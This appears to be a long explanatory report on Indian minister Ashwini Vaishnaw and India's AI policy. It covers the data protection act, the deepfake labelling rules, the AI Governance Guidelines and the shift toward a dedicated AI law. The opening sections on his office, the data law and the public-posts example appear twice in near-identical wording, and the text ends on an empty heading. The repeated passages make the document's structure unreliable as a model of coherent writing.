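# Ashwini Vaishnaw and India's AI policy, 2021–2026

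## Vaishnaw's office and the binding rules made under him

Ashwini Vaishnaw (born 1970) has been India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology since 7 July 2021. He belongs to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and represents Odisha in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. His ministry, known as MeitY, writes the rules for online platforms and personal data, runs the national AI programme and handles AI safety. India has no general AI law, so the rules that bind AI companies come from data protection law and platform liability law, both of which have changed a great deal under Vaishnaw.

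Vaishnaw trained as an electronics engineer in Jodhpur, took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, and in 1994 joined the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service. He administered two districts in Odisha and in 2003 moved to the office of Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. After an MBA at the Wharton School, he held senior posts in the rail businesses of General Electric and Siemens, and in 2012 he set up two car-parts companies in Gujarat. He entered Parliament in 2019, and two years later Prime Minister Narendra Modi made him minister for railways, communications and electronics. In June 2024 he gave up communications and took on information and broadcasting. He still holds railways and electronics, so he is now responsible for both online platforms and broadcasting.

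### Who decides what

MeitY drafts India's law on information technology and data. It oversees the national computer emergency team (CERT-In), the National Informatics Centre, which supplies government computing, and the authority that issues Aadhaar identity numbers to residents. Its budget for 2026–27 is about 216 billion rupees (21,600 crore).

As cabinet minister, Vaishnaw sets policy and answers for it in Parliament. A minister of state works under him: Rajeev Chandrasekhar until June 2024, and Jitin Prasada since. The secretary, S. Krishnan, a career official, heads the ministry's staff. Press reports often don't distinguish between these three levels, which matters when deciding what to credit to Vaishnaw. Krishnan said in July 2026 that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). Vaishnaw took up the subject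 in October, saying "I will request the department to come out with" a consultation paper (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). A joint secretary, Ajit Kumar, signed the deepfake rules of February 2026 (TelecomLive, *Government's new IT rules make AI content labelling mandatory*, 2026). Vaishnaw is responsible for all of this work, but he did not personally draft it.

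The ministry's instruments differ a good deal in legal force. A statute needs a vote in both houses of Parliament. The government can make legally binding rules without such a vote, under a power granted by a statute. Under the data protection statute, for instance, it must first publish a draft, and the rules may not contradict the Act. It must then lay the final rules before both houses for thirty days, and the houses can jointly change or cancel them. An advisory is a weaker instrument, a letter explaining how the ministry interprets companies' existing duties. It cannot create new duties, but a platform that ignores it risks a dispute over the existing ones. MeitY issued an advisory to platforms about untested AI models in March 2024. Guidelines, such as the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, have no legal force.

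How quickly India regulates depends largely on whether it uses a statute or ministry rules. India took six years to get from an expert committee on data protection to a statute, while the deepfake rules took effect ten days after the ministry notified them.

### The data protection law

The government appointed that committee in 2017, under Justice B. N. Srikrishna. A first bill reached Parliament in December 2019 and spent two years with a joint committee. In August 2022, a year into Vaishnaw's term, the government withdrew it and started again, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023). The government introduced the replacement bill on 3 August 2023, both houses had passed it by 9 August, and the president assented on 11 August, according to Commercial Law Publishers' *Handbook on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act,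 2023*.

The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), or DPDP Act, applies to AI through its definitions, though it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". It defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual, and processing as any wholly or partly automated operation on such data in digital form, from collection to erasure. Training a model on people's messages is plainly processing, and so is running one on their loan applications.

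A "data fiduciary", the Act's term for whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, needs either the person's consent or one of a closed list of "certain legitimate uses". Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data necessary for the purpose in the notice. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries cannot use them to train a model under the same consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must then normally stop processing the data and erase it. The Act has no provision for models already trained on that data. The legitimate uses include medical emergencies, court orders, employment and state benefits. They do not include a company's own business interests, which European law accepts as a ground if they outweigh the individual's interests.

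Some duties affect AI more directly. A company that is likely to use personal data to make a decision affecting someone must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent, which matters to any lender that scores borrowers automatically. Companies need a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under eighteen, and may not monitor children's behaviour or target advertising at them, though the government can grant exceptions. The government may also designate large or sensitive operators as "significant" data fiduciaries, which must appoint an independent auditor and carry out periodic impact assessments.

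The Data Protection Board of India is to enforce all this. Its largest penalty is 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), for failing to take reasonable security safeguards against a data breach. The maximum for failing to report a breach is 200 crore. Most other violations, including processing data without a lawful ground, carry a maximum of 50 crore. The Board may impose a penalty only if it finds the violation significant, and the money goes to the government, not to the person harmed. The government can raise the maximums by notification, up to double.

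### An example: training on public posts

Suppose a developer in Bengaluru collects ten million public social media posts to train a language model. Many of the posts include names, which are personal data, so collecting them counts as processing personal data.

The Act does not apply to personal data that an individual has made publicly available herself. The example in the Act is a person blogging her views on social media. If a woman posts about her own illness, a developer who trains a model on the post does not need her consent, does not have to notify her and does not have to erase the post from the training set if she asks. The Act also does not apply to personal data that someone else was legally required to publish.

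If the woman describes her neighbour's illness in a post, the Act applies to the neighbour's data, because the neighbour did not make it public and no law obliged the woman to. The developer would need the neighbour's consent, which is hardly practical at this scale, because none of the legitimate uses fits. The only other option is the exemption for processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, which applies if the developer follows prescribed standards and makes no decision specific to the individual. The Act does not define "research", so it is unclear whether training a commercial product counts.

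If the exemption doesn't apply, the neighbour can complain to the developer and then to the Board, and the developer risks a penalty of up to 50 crore rupees. But the rights to see one's data and have it erased on request cover only data that a person has consented to hand over, so someone whose data a developer scraped without asking is in a weaker position than an ordinary customer. The government may also exempt the developer as a startup by notification, in which case the duties of notice and accuracy no longer apply.

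The same dataset contains both what people posted about themselves and what others posted about them, and no filter reliably separates the two. I read the Act as permissive toward training, though it leaves developers with a legal risk they cannot fully remove.

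## Vaishnaw's office and the binding rules made under him

Ashwini Vaishnaw (born 1970) is an Indian politician who has been Minister of Electronics and Information Technology since 7 July 2021. He belongs to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and represents the state of Odisha in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. His ministry (MeitY) writes the rules for online platforms and personal data, runs the national AI programme and handles AI safety. India has no general AI law. The binding rules for AI companies come from data protection and platform liability law, and both have changed a great deal under Vaishnaw.

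Vaishnaw trained as an electronics engineer in Jodhpur, took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, and in 1994 joined the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service. He headed the administration of two districts in Odisha and in 2003 moved to the office of Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. After an MBA at the Wharton School, he held senior posts in the rail businesses of General Electric and Siemens, and in 2012 he set up two car-parts companies in Gujarat. He entered Parliament in 2019 and two years later became minister for railways, communications and electronics. In June 2024 he gave up communications and took on information and broadcasting. He still holds railways and electronics, so he is now responsible for both online platforms and broadcasting.

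### Who decides what

MeitY drafts India's law on information technology and data. It oversees CERT-In (the national computer emergency team), the National Informatics Centre (which supplies government computing), and the authority that issues Aadhaar identity numbers to residents. The ministry's budget for 2026–27 is about 216 billion rupees (21,600 crore).

As cabinet minister, Vaishnaw sets policy and answers for it in Parliament, but he does not necessarily write it himself. Rajeev Chandrasekhar served under him as minister of state until June 2024, and Jitin Prasada has held the post since. The secretary, S. Krishnan, is a career official who heads the ministry's staff. In July 2026, Krishnan said that India might need a dedicated AI law, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Vaishnaw took up the subject in October, saying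 "I will request the department to come out with" a consultation paper, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). A joint secretary, Ajit Kumar, signed the deepfake rules of February 2026, according to TelecomLive's *Government's new IT rules make AI content labelling mandatory* (2026).

The ministry's instruments differ considerably in legal force. A statute needs a vote in both houses of Parliament. The government can make binding rules without such a vote, under a power granted by a statute. Under the data protection statute, for instance, it must first publish a draft, and the rules may not contradict the Act. It must then lay the final rules before both houses for thirty days, and the houses can jointly change or cancel them. An advisory is a letter explaining how the ministry interprets companies' existing duties. It cannot create new duties,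 but a platform that ignores it risks a dispute over the existing ones. MeitY used this form in March 2024 to address platforms about untested AI models. Guidelines, such as the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, have no legal force.

How fast India regulates depends largely on whether it passes a statute or has a ministry issue rules. India took six years to go from an expert committee on data protection to a statute, but the deepfake rules took effect ten days after the ministry notified them.

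### The data protection law

The government appointed that committee in 2017, under Justice B. N. Srikrishna. A first bill reached Parliament in December 2019 and spent two years with a joint committee. In August 2022, a year into Vaishnaw's term, the government withdrew it and started again, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023). The replacement bill entered Parliament on 3 August 2023, both houses had passed it by 9 August, and the president assented on 11 August, according to Commercial Law Publishers' *Handbook on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*.

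The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), or DPDP Act, applies to AI through its definitions, although the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. It defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual, and processing as any wholly or partly automated operation on such data in digital form, from collection to erasure. Training a model on people's messages is plainly processing, as is running one on their loan applications.

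Under the Act, a "data fiduciary" (whoever decides the purpose and means of processing) needs either the person's consent or one of a closed list of "certain legitimate uses". Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data necessary for the purpose in the notice. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries cannot rely on the same consent to feed them to a model. If a customer withdraws consent, the company must normally stop processing and erase the data, but the Act has no provision for models already trained on them. The legitimate uses include medical emergencies, court orders, employment and state benefits, but not a company's own business interests, which European law accepts as a ground unless the individual's interests override them.

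Some duties affect AI more directly. A company likely to use personal data to make a decision that affects someone must ensure the data are complete, accurate and consistent, which matters to lenders that score borrowers automatically. Companies need a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under eighteen, and may not monitor children's behaviour or target advertising at them, though the government can grant exceptions. The government may also designate large or sensitive operators as "significant" data fiduciaries, which must appoint an independent auditor and carry out periodic impact assessments.

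A new body, the Data Protection Board of India, handles enforcement. Its largest penalty is 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), for failing to take reasonable safeguards against a data breach. The maximum is 200 crore for failing to report a breach and 50 crore for most other violations, including processing data without a lawful ground. The Board may impose a penalty only if it finds the violation significant, and the money goes to the state, not to the person harmed. The government can raise these maximums by notification, up to double.

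### An example: training on public posts

If a developer in Bengaluru collects ten million public social media posts to train a language model, the developer is processing personal data, because many of the posts include names.

The Act does not apply to personal data that an individual has made publicly available herself, and its illustration is a person blogging her views on social media. If a woman posts about her own illness, the Act does not require a developer to get her consent, notify her, or remove the post from the training set if she objects. The same exemption covers data that someone was legally obliged to publish.

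If the woman posts about her neighbour's illness, the Act applies to the neighbour's data, because the neighbour did not make it public and no law required the woman to do so. None of the Act's legitimate uses fits, so the developer would need the neighbour's consent, which is hardly practicable at this scale. The remaining option is an exemption for processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that the developer follows prescribed standards and does not use the data for a decision about a specific individual. The Act does not define "research", so it is unclear whether training a commercial product counts.

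If the exemption fails, the neighbour can complain to the developer and then to the Board, and the developer risks a penalty of up to 50 crore rupees. But the rights to see one's data and have it erased on request apply only to processing that a person has consented to. Someone whose data a developer scraped without asking therefore lacks these two rights, which an ordinary customer has. If the government has used its power to exempt the developer by notification as a startup, the developer is also free of the duties of notice, accuracy and erasure.

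Both kinds of post will be in the same dataset and would be hard to separate. The Act is permissive towards training, but it leaves a legal risk that even a careful developer cannot fully remove.

### A law that arrives in stages

None of these duties applies yet. MeitY notified the detailed rules on 14 November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments and suggestions by the count of the government's Press Information Bureau. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas gives three start dates (the handbook's are a day earlier):

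| Start date | What comes into force |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Definitions, creation of the Board, bar on civil suits in matters within the Board's powers, change to the Right to Information Act |
| 14 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent |
| 14 May 2027 | Grounds for processing, individual rights, exemptions, most of the Board's powers, penalties |

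A phased start is reasonable, since companies need time to rebuild their systems. The order is harder to defend, because the restriction on the public's access to information took effect at once, eighteen months before the protections for individuals.

Appointments to the Data Protection Board are also late. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). That same day, the ministry announced that companies could apply to the Board to become consent managers, through a portal Krishnan had launched, although the Board still had no members (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Chaudhary (2026) observed in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were already referring litigants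 to the Board.

### Objections to the data law

The longest-running dispute concerns the state's freedom to process personal data. There is a good case for letting government process some data without fresh consent. Rescue workers cannot collect signatures after an earthquake, and a woman enrolled in a maternity scheme gains if officials can use the same data to check what else she is entitled to. The Act provides for both situations, but it also lets the government exempt any state body from the entire Act in the interests of, among other things, security or public order, without any test of necessity or proportionality. An exempted police agency could train a face recognition system on any personal data it holds without owing anyone a duty under the Act. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, criticises the state's freedom to process data without consent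 on this ground of proportionality. The need to act in emergencies does not answer this criticism, because the Act covers emergencies separately.

Critics, including Siddiqui (2026) in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, also doubt the Board's independence. The Act requires the Board to "function as an independent body", protects members' pay and gives them a hearing before removal. But the government appoints every member for only two years, may reappoint them, and must approve the Board's staffing. Short renewable terms are a poor fit because the ministry recruiting the members also oversees the Aadhaar authority, one of the bodies they might have to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* points out that the Board can investigate and fine but cannot issue guidance or regulations. The ministry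 and the courts therefore decide what a word like "research" means.

Then there is the Right to Information Act 2005, under which citizens can obtain records from public authorities. It used to shield personal information unless a larger public interest justified disclosure. The DPDP Act replaced that clause with six words, "information which relates to personal information", and no exception. An authority may still release exempt material under a separate provision if the public interest outweighs the harm, and this is the best defence of the change. The Supreme Court heard challenges on 7 August 2026, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi put the issue as a choice between a blanket prohibition and "a proportionate approach", Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*

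News publishers have also challenged the Act, which has no exemption for journalism. A reporter who writes about an official's private dealings might have to give the official notice and seek consent. An association of 21 publishers, including companies from the Ambani and Adani business groups, took this to the Supreme Court in October 2026. It also objected to the government's power to demand information from any data fiduciary without judicial oversight. The judges refused to suspend the law before hearing the government and set the next hearing for 17 November, according to Roy and Chatterjee's *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* (2026). The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026) adds that the Editors Guild and DIGIPUB, a body of digital news outlets, had raised similar concerns earlier. It is awkward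 for the law's defenders that a reporter may need permission to use one leaked document when someone scraping millions of people's own posts, as in the Bengaluru developer's case, needs none.

The government has generally defended the rules as "practical and innovation-friendly", in the Press Information Bureau's words, and as the product of wide consultation. That is a fair defence of the rules, but the exemptions, the appointments and the information clause are in the Act, and consultation on the rules could not have changed them.

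### The rules on deepfakes

The other body of binding law concerns the content platforms carry. Under the Information Technology Act 2000, a platform is not liable for its users' posts as long as it meets certain duties, a protection called safe harbour. The IT Rules of 2021, which predate Vaishnaw's appointment, set out these duties, and a platform that breaches them risks losing safe harbour.

Vaishnaw promised in November 2023 to act on deepfakes. MeitY published draft amendments to the IT rules in October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendments treat "synthetically generated information" like any other information when it is used for an unlawful act, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). The term covers audio and images made or altered by computer that appear real and depict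 a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. It does not cover AI-written text.

If a company's tool produces a video with a politician's cloned voice, the company must label the video prominently and embed a marker of its origin, according to Outlook Business's *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules* (2026) explains that a large social media platform must ask the user uploading the video whether it is synthetic, and check the answer with technical tools before publishing it. If a court or a competent authority then orders the platform to remove the video, it must do so within three hours, down from 36. A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its safe harbour.

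The final text is narrower than the draft. According to LawChakra (2026), a senior official said it would exempt phone cameras' automatic enhancements, and LexisNexis (2026) lists further exclusions for routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Without these exclusions, nearly every photograph taken on a modern phone might have needed a label, which would have made the labels uninformative. The draft also prescribed a size for the label, while the final rules require only that it be prominent, which gives designers more freedom but leaves more open to dispute.

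The rules are hard to implement because embedded markers often vanish when someone screenshots or re-encodes a file, and detection tools miss some fakes and flag some real content. People who make harmful fakes are also the least likely to declare them. The ministry addressed this by requiring reasonable rather than perfect technical measures, but a platform will learn what counts as reasonable only when its safe harbour is in dispute.

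The free-speech objection is stronger, and it has less to do with AI than the headlines suggested. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) makes clear that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, so they cover a genuine video of a protest as much as a fake one. Three hours leave a platform little time to question an order. It loses almost nothing by wrongly removing a post but may lose its legal protection by wrongly keeping one, so platforms can be expected to remove posts first. The rules do offer a safeguard, since the deadline starts only with an order from a court or authority and not with a user's complaint. But where the authority is part of the government, that safeguard is weakest for criticism of the government. The labelling duty is much easier to defend, since a labelled post stays up.

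Vaishnaw's case rests on the speed and scale of harm. "People believe them," he said of deepfakes in October 2026, IANS reported, and a fake that circulates for a day and a half has usually caused its harm by then. That argument supports a short deadline for deepfakes, but not obviously for everything else. He also does not seem to regard the February rules as sufficient. Eight months after they took effect, he again named deepfakes as a major focus, this time of the planned paper on AI regulation, as The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

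## From light regulation to a proposed AI law

The deepfake rules are unusual for Vaishnaw, who for most of his term argued that India should regulate AI lightly. In April 2023 he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government had no intention of regulating the technology's growth, according to Editorji's *Indian Government prioritises responsible AI practices over regulation*. He held that position, with some qualifications, until June 2026, when he called for a new law.

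### The case for light regulation

Vaishnaw's case starts from India's existing laws. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster imitates a voice himself or clones it with software, and a bank is accountable to the Reserve Bank of India for its lending whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. On this view, a separate AI law would mostly duplicate existing duties, and regulators who already know banking or insurance would enforce them better than a new AI office could.

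He relied on this argument in December 2024, when Rajeev Shukla, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government planned an AI law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw's written answer, in the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), listed hallucination (false output presented as fact), bias, misinformation and deepfakes as risks. He pointed to the IT Rules and the DPDP Act as protection against them. He also mentioned that an advisory group under the government's principal scientific adviser was working on a framework for India, but he did not say whether the government planned a law.

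He also argued that rules burden a young industry. "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation," he said, according to Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. A startup in Pune cannot spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of millions of users, as a global company can. The ministry can also revise guidelines in weeks, while a mistake in an AI statute might take years to correct, judging by the data protection law. A law drafted in April 2023 would have been about chatbots, but by the summer of 2026 Indian bank regulators were worrying about models that can find and exploit security flaws.

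The third argument is that a law alone does not ensure safety. When NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, launched two AI reports, Vaishnaw contrasted India with countries that treat AI safety "as a legal challenge, believing a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. A ban on deepfakes, for example, does little if platforms cannot tell which videos are fake.

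Vaishnaw did not rule out legislation. In September 2025 he said that a framework would come first and that the parts needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). In December 2024 he had told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of a new law if there was enough consensus. BestMediaInfo's *Govt open to AI regulation law, says Ashwini Vaishnaw* presented this as openness to regulating AI, but in the fuller account in The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology*, he was talking about accountability, free speech and the news, so the remark is weaker evidence of openness to an AI law than it first appears.

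### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw calls his alternative to relying on law alone "techno-legal". Under this approach, the government pays for technical tools that make it possible to carry out and enforce legal duties. In January 2026 he spoke of homegrown tools that would produce safeguards a court could accept (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*). By July the government was supporting thirteen projects on topics such as deepfake detection, bias and privacy, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column for privacy professionals.

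The February 2026 rules require large platforms to use technical tools to check whether an upload is synthetic. One such tool is a deepfake detector, which is itself an AI model. Developers train it on genuine and faked recordings until it can pick up traces of forgery, such as lips that move slightly out of step with the sound. The detector gives each new video a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it labels the video or sends it to a human reviewer.

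Suppose users upload a million videos in a day, a thousand of which are deepfakes, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos. That would be a good result outside a laboratory. The detector would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten flagged videos would be real. It is still useful because it narrows a million videos to about eleven thousand. But someone has to decide what happens to those videos, who may appeal, and how much weight a court should give the detector's score. Better detectors will make these legal questions less frequent but won't settle them.

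The approach works best for harms that a tool can measure, but even those tools become outdated. Vaishnaw himself said in October 2026 that deepfakes were improving quickly, and a detector trained on last year's fakes will miss more of this year's. The approach helps much less with liability. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, software cannot determine whether the developer, the hospital that deployed it or the patient should bear the loss.

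### The AI Governance Guidelines

The AI Governance Guidelines are the fullest statement of Vaishnaw's earlier position. MeitY set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and told it to draw on existing laws and review developments abroad, according to the Press Information Bureau. Vaishnaw said the framework was based on more than 3,000 consultations. He hoped to launch it by 28 September, but it came out on 5 November.

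The committee set out seven principles: trust as the foundation, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most would fit almost any country's AI policy, but "innovation over restraint" is distinctive and close to Vaishnaw's remark about trade-offs. At the launch, however, the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called "Do No Harm" the core of the framework, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

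The recommendations fall into six areas:

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Wider access to computing power and data |
| Capacity building | Training for officials, workers and the public |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws for gaps, with amendments where needed |
| Risk mitigation | A risk framework suited to India, and voluntary safeguards |
| Accountability | Liability that depends on a company's role and the level of risk, complaint channels, transparency reports |
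| Institutions | A governance group, an expert committee and a safety institute |

Companies must still obey existing law. Everything else is voluntary, including transparency reports, complaint channels for people harmed by AI systems, and the adoption of technical standards. A company that ignores all of these faces no penalty unless it also breaks the law. The review of existing laws may matter most, since IANS lists liability, copyright and content authentication among the subjects it should cover, and finding gaps would be an argument for filling them.

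The governance group brings ministries together, the expert committee advises it, and the safety institute does research and testing. Nadkarni reports that the government set up the first two in April 2026, naming the governance group the AI Governance and Economic Group. The Guidelines give neither of those two the power to inspect or fine a company.

On 19 December 2025 Prasada, the minister of state, told the Rajya Sabha that a new "horizontal" law, meaning one that covers AI in every sector, was "not required at this stage". The government would rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and would not create new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The Press Information Bureau titled its official summary *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), which is hard to reconcile with the summary's contents. Guidelines without legal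 force cannot forbid a deployment, so any restriction has to come from an existing law or regulator.

Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, had been plainer at an industry meeting three days before. He said that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

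### How the position changed in 2026

Pressure for a law came first from Parliament. On 30 March 2026 its cross-party Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examines MeitY's work, presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The report recommended that the government examine whether a comprehensive AI law was feasible. Singh (2026) reports in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* that the ministry still thought the data protection rules and the new three-hour deadline for deepfakes were enough.

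Less than three months later Vaishnaw disagreed with his own ministry's stated position. In an interview published on 11 June he said there was "a requirement for a new law", because AI had made conditions very different from those of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. He called the topic very complex and said the ministry was talking to industry. *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) described this as a reversal of both the ministry's position and his 2023 reply. That description is fair for the 2023 reply, but compared with what he said in September 2025, his call for a law looks more like a judgement that the time for the second step had come. Nothing in the December statement had suggested that it would come within six months.

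On 3 July, Krishnan said existing laws, with new rules made under them, had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, but "the time is getting right" for something more, Kumar reported. On 9 July, Krishnan announced talks with interested groups and the start of drafting.

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Safety would be "the most important point". The paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and training for workers, and industry would have to take "primary responsibility" for the risks, according to The New Indian Express. He did not define "primary responsibility", which could mean strict legal liability for developers or companies largely regulating themselves. He also repeated that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation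 consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The paper would form the basis for "regulations", which could cover rules under the existing IT Act as well as a new statute.

He was more definite on 23 October, when he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) adds that he wanted human oversight across AI systems and urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. India would be among them by the Stanford University ranking he cited to Parliament in 2024, which placed it in the top four with the United States, China and Britain. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI fast,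 but proposed no duties for any of them.

Vaishnaw has given only brief reasons for the change. In June he cited the age of the IT Act, and on 8 October he said that people were finding deepfakes harder to recognise. On 23 October he spoke of the threshold but did not say what had prompted the change, EconoTimes noted. The Act's age cannot explain the timing, because the Act was already 25 years old when his ministry told Parliament that it was sufficient.

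The consultation paper was due by 8 November. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 6 December and that MeitY gave those developments as the reason. The article also mentions worldwide concern over AI and encryption. The delay gives some support to Vaishnaw's old argument, since a field that moves too fast for a consultation paper will also move too fast for a detailed statute. But models will keep developing, and if MeitY postpones the paper each time they do, it will never publish it.

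### Does existing law reach the models themselves?

Supporters and opponents of an AI law disagree partly about what existing law covers. Those who think it covers enough can point to two court orders that didn't require an AI law. On 1 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts with deepfakes of Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, and on 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down fabricated material about the minister Nitin Gadkari. But both men are prominent politicians with access to good lawyers, and the Bombay judges asked why platforms had no effective way of dealing with clearly abusive material before the victim went to court.

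The Reserve Bank is the best example of a sector regulator acting on AI. In early June it gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI, Nadkarni reports. Its officials were also discussing "Mythos-class" models with the government, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 24 June it published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of the models they use, including those they buy from others. Parliament could not have passed a law this quickly, but a sector regulator's power is limited. The Reserve Bank can tell a bank to prepare for a Mythos-class model but cannot tell the developer to test it before release.

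Another gap concerns chatbots. Manish Tewari, an opposition member of the Lok Sabha, asked in the summer whether they count as "intermediaries", the IT Act's term for services that carry other people's content and can claim safe harbour. Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and the applicable provisions. That may be legally correct, but it leaves developers unsure whether they are liable for what their chatbots write.

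Vaishnaw's claims for the data protection law were too broad. In December 2025 he told the Lok Sabha that "now anybody who uses personal data" of an Indian citizen would need consent and have to respect a right to be forgotten, according to Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. Those duties start only in May 2027, and they do not cover data that people have made public themselves, which is a large part of what developers train on. The parliamentary committee therefore had good grounds for its request. Existing law deals reasonably well with people and companies that misuse AI, but it barely regulates the companies that build the models.

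### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

The Guidelines depend on companies doing more than the law requires. Reporting is voluntary too, so nobody knows how many companies do this, and the available evidence is indirect.

IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches, which Nadkarni summarises, found that breaches cost Indian organisations an average of 213 million rupees if they made extensive use of AI and automation in their security, and 316 million if they used none. The whole difference cannot be attributed to the tools, because the first group may also be better run. But the tools probably do save money, and only 32% of organisations reported using them extensively. It is therefore optimistic to expect organisations to adopt precautions that mainly protect other people.

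A second case involves Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. MeitY sent the company a notice after an investigation found paid advertisements with child sexual abuse material on its platforms. Researchers later reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing. Meta was already under binding duties, with its safe harbour at stake, and those did not prevent the failure. The case therefore supports better enforcement at least as much as new duties, although supporters of a law could take it as proof that companies do not police themselves.

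### Would a law slow Indian firms?

Industry's fears have a precedent in the ministry's first advisory on untested AI models, which told platforms in March 2024 to get the government's permission before releasing them. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement. Krishnan addressed the same concern in December 2025, saying that "under no circumstances" did the government want to get in the way of innovation.

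There is little direct evidence that rules slow Indian AI firms. In his 2024 answer, Vaishnaw cited the Stanford ranking and figures from GitHub, a code-sharing site, that put India's share of projects at 24%. These figures show that India has a large and skilled workforce, but not that light regulation produced it. India's software industry was large long before anyone proposed an AI law.

Companies have faced official interference even without an AI law. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames in the summer of 2026, MeitY gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under the IT Act. The ministry also asked the company to delay the Indian launch until consultations were finished. Nadkarni notes that this raised the question of whether the ministry was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch. Companies cannot plan for this kind of intervention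 as they could for the requirements of a statute.

Nadkarni, a senior executive at the Indian software company Persistent Systems, thinks a central law could bring some order to the current mixture of principles, sector rules and court decisions, provided it does not slow innovation. Whether it would slow innovation depends heavily on whom it covers. A law that required only the developers of the most powerful models to test them would hardly affect a startup that adapts someone else's model to read crop prices aloud in Odia, but one that required a licence for every AI product could put that startup out of business. Vaishnaw has not said which kind of law he has in mind.

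## Public money for computing, Indian models and chips

Vaishnaw also shapes Indian AI through what his ministry funds. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (a little over a billion dollars) to subsidise computing power, models, data and training. The India Semiconductor Mission has 76,000 crore rupees to subsidise chip factories and design. Most of the AI money remains unspent, and none of the approved factories can make the chips that companies use to train leading models.

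### The IndiaAI Mission's budget

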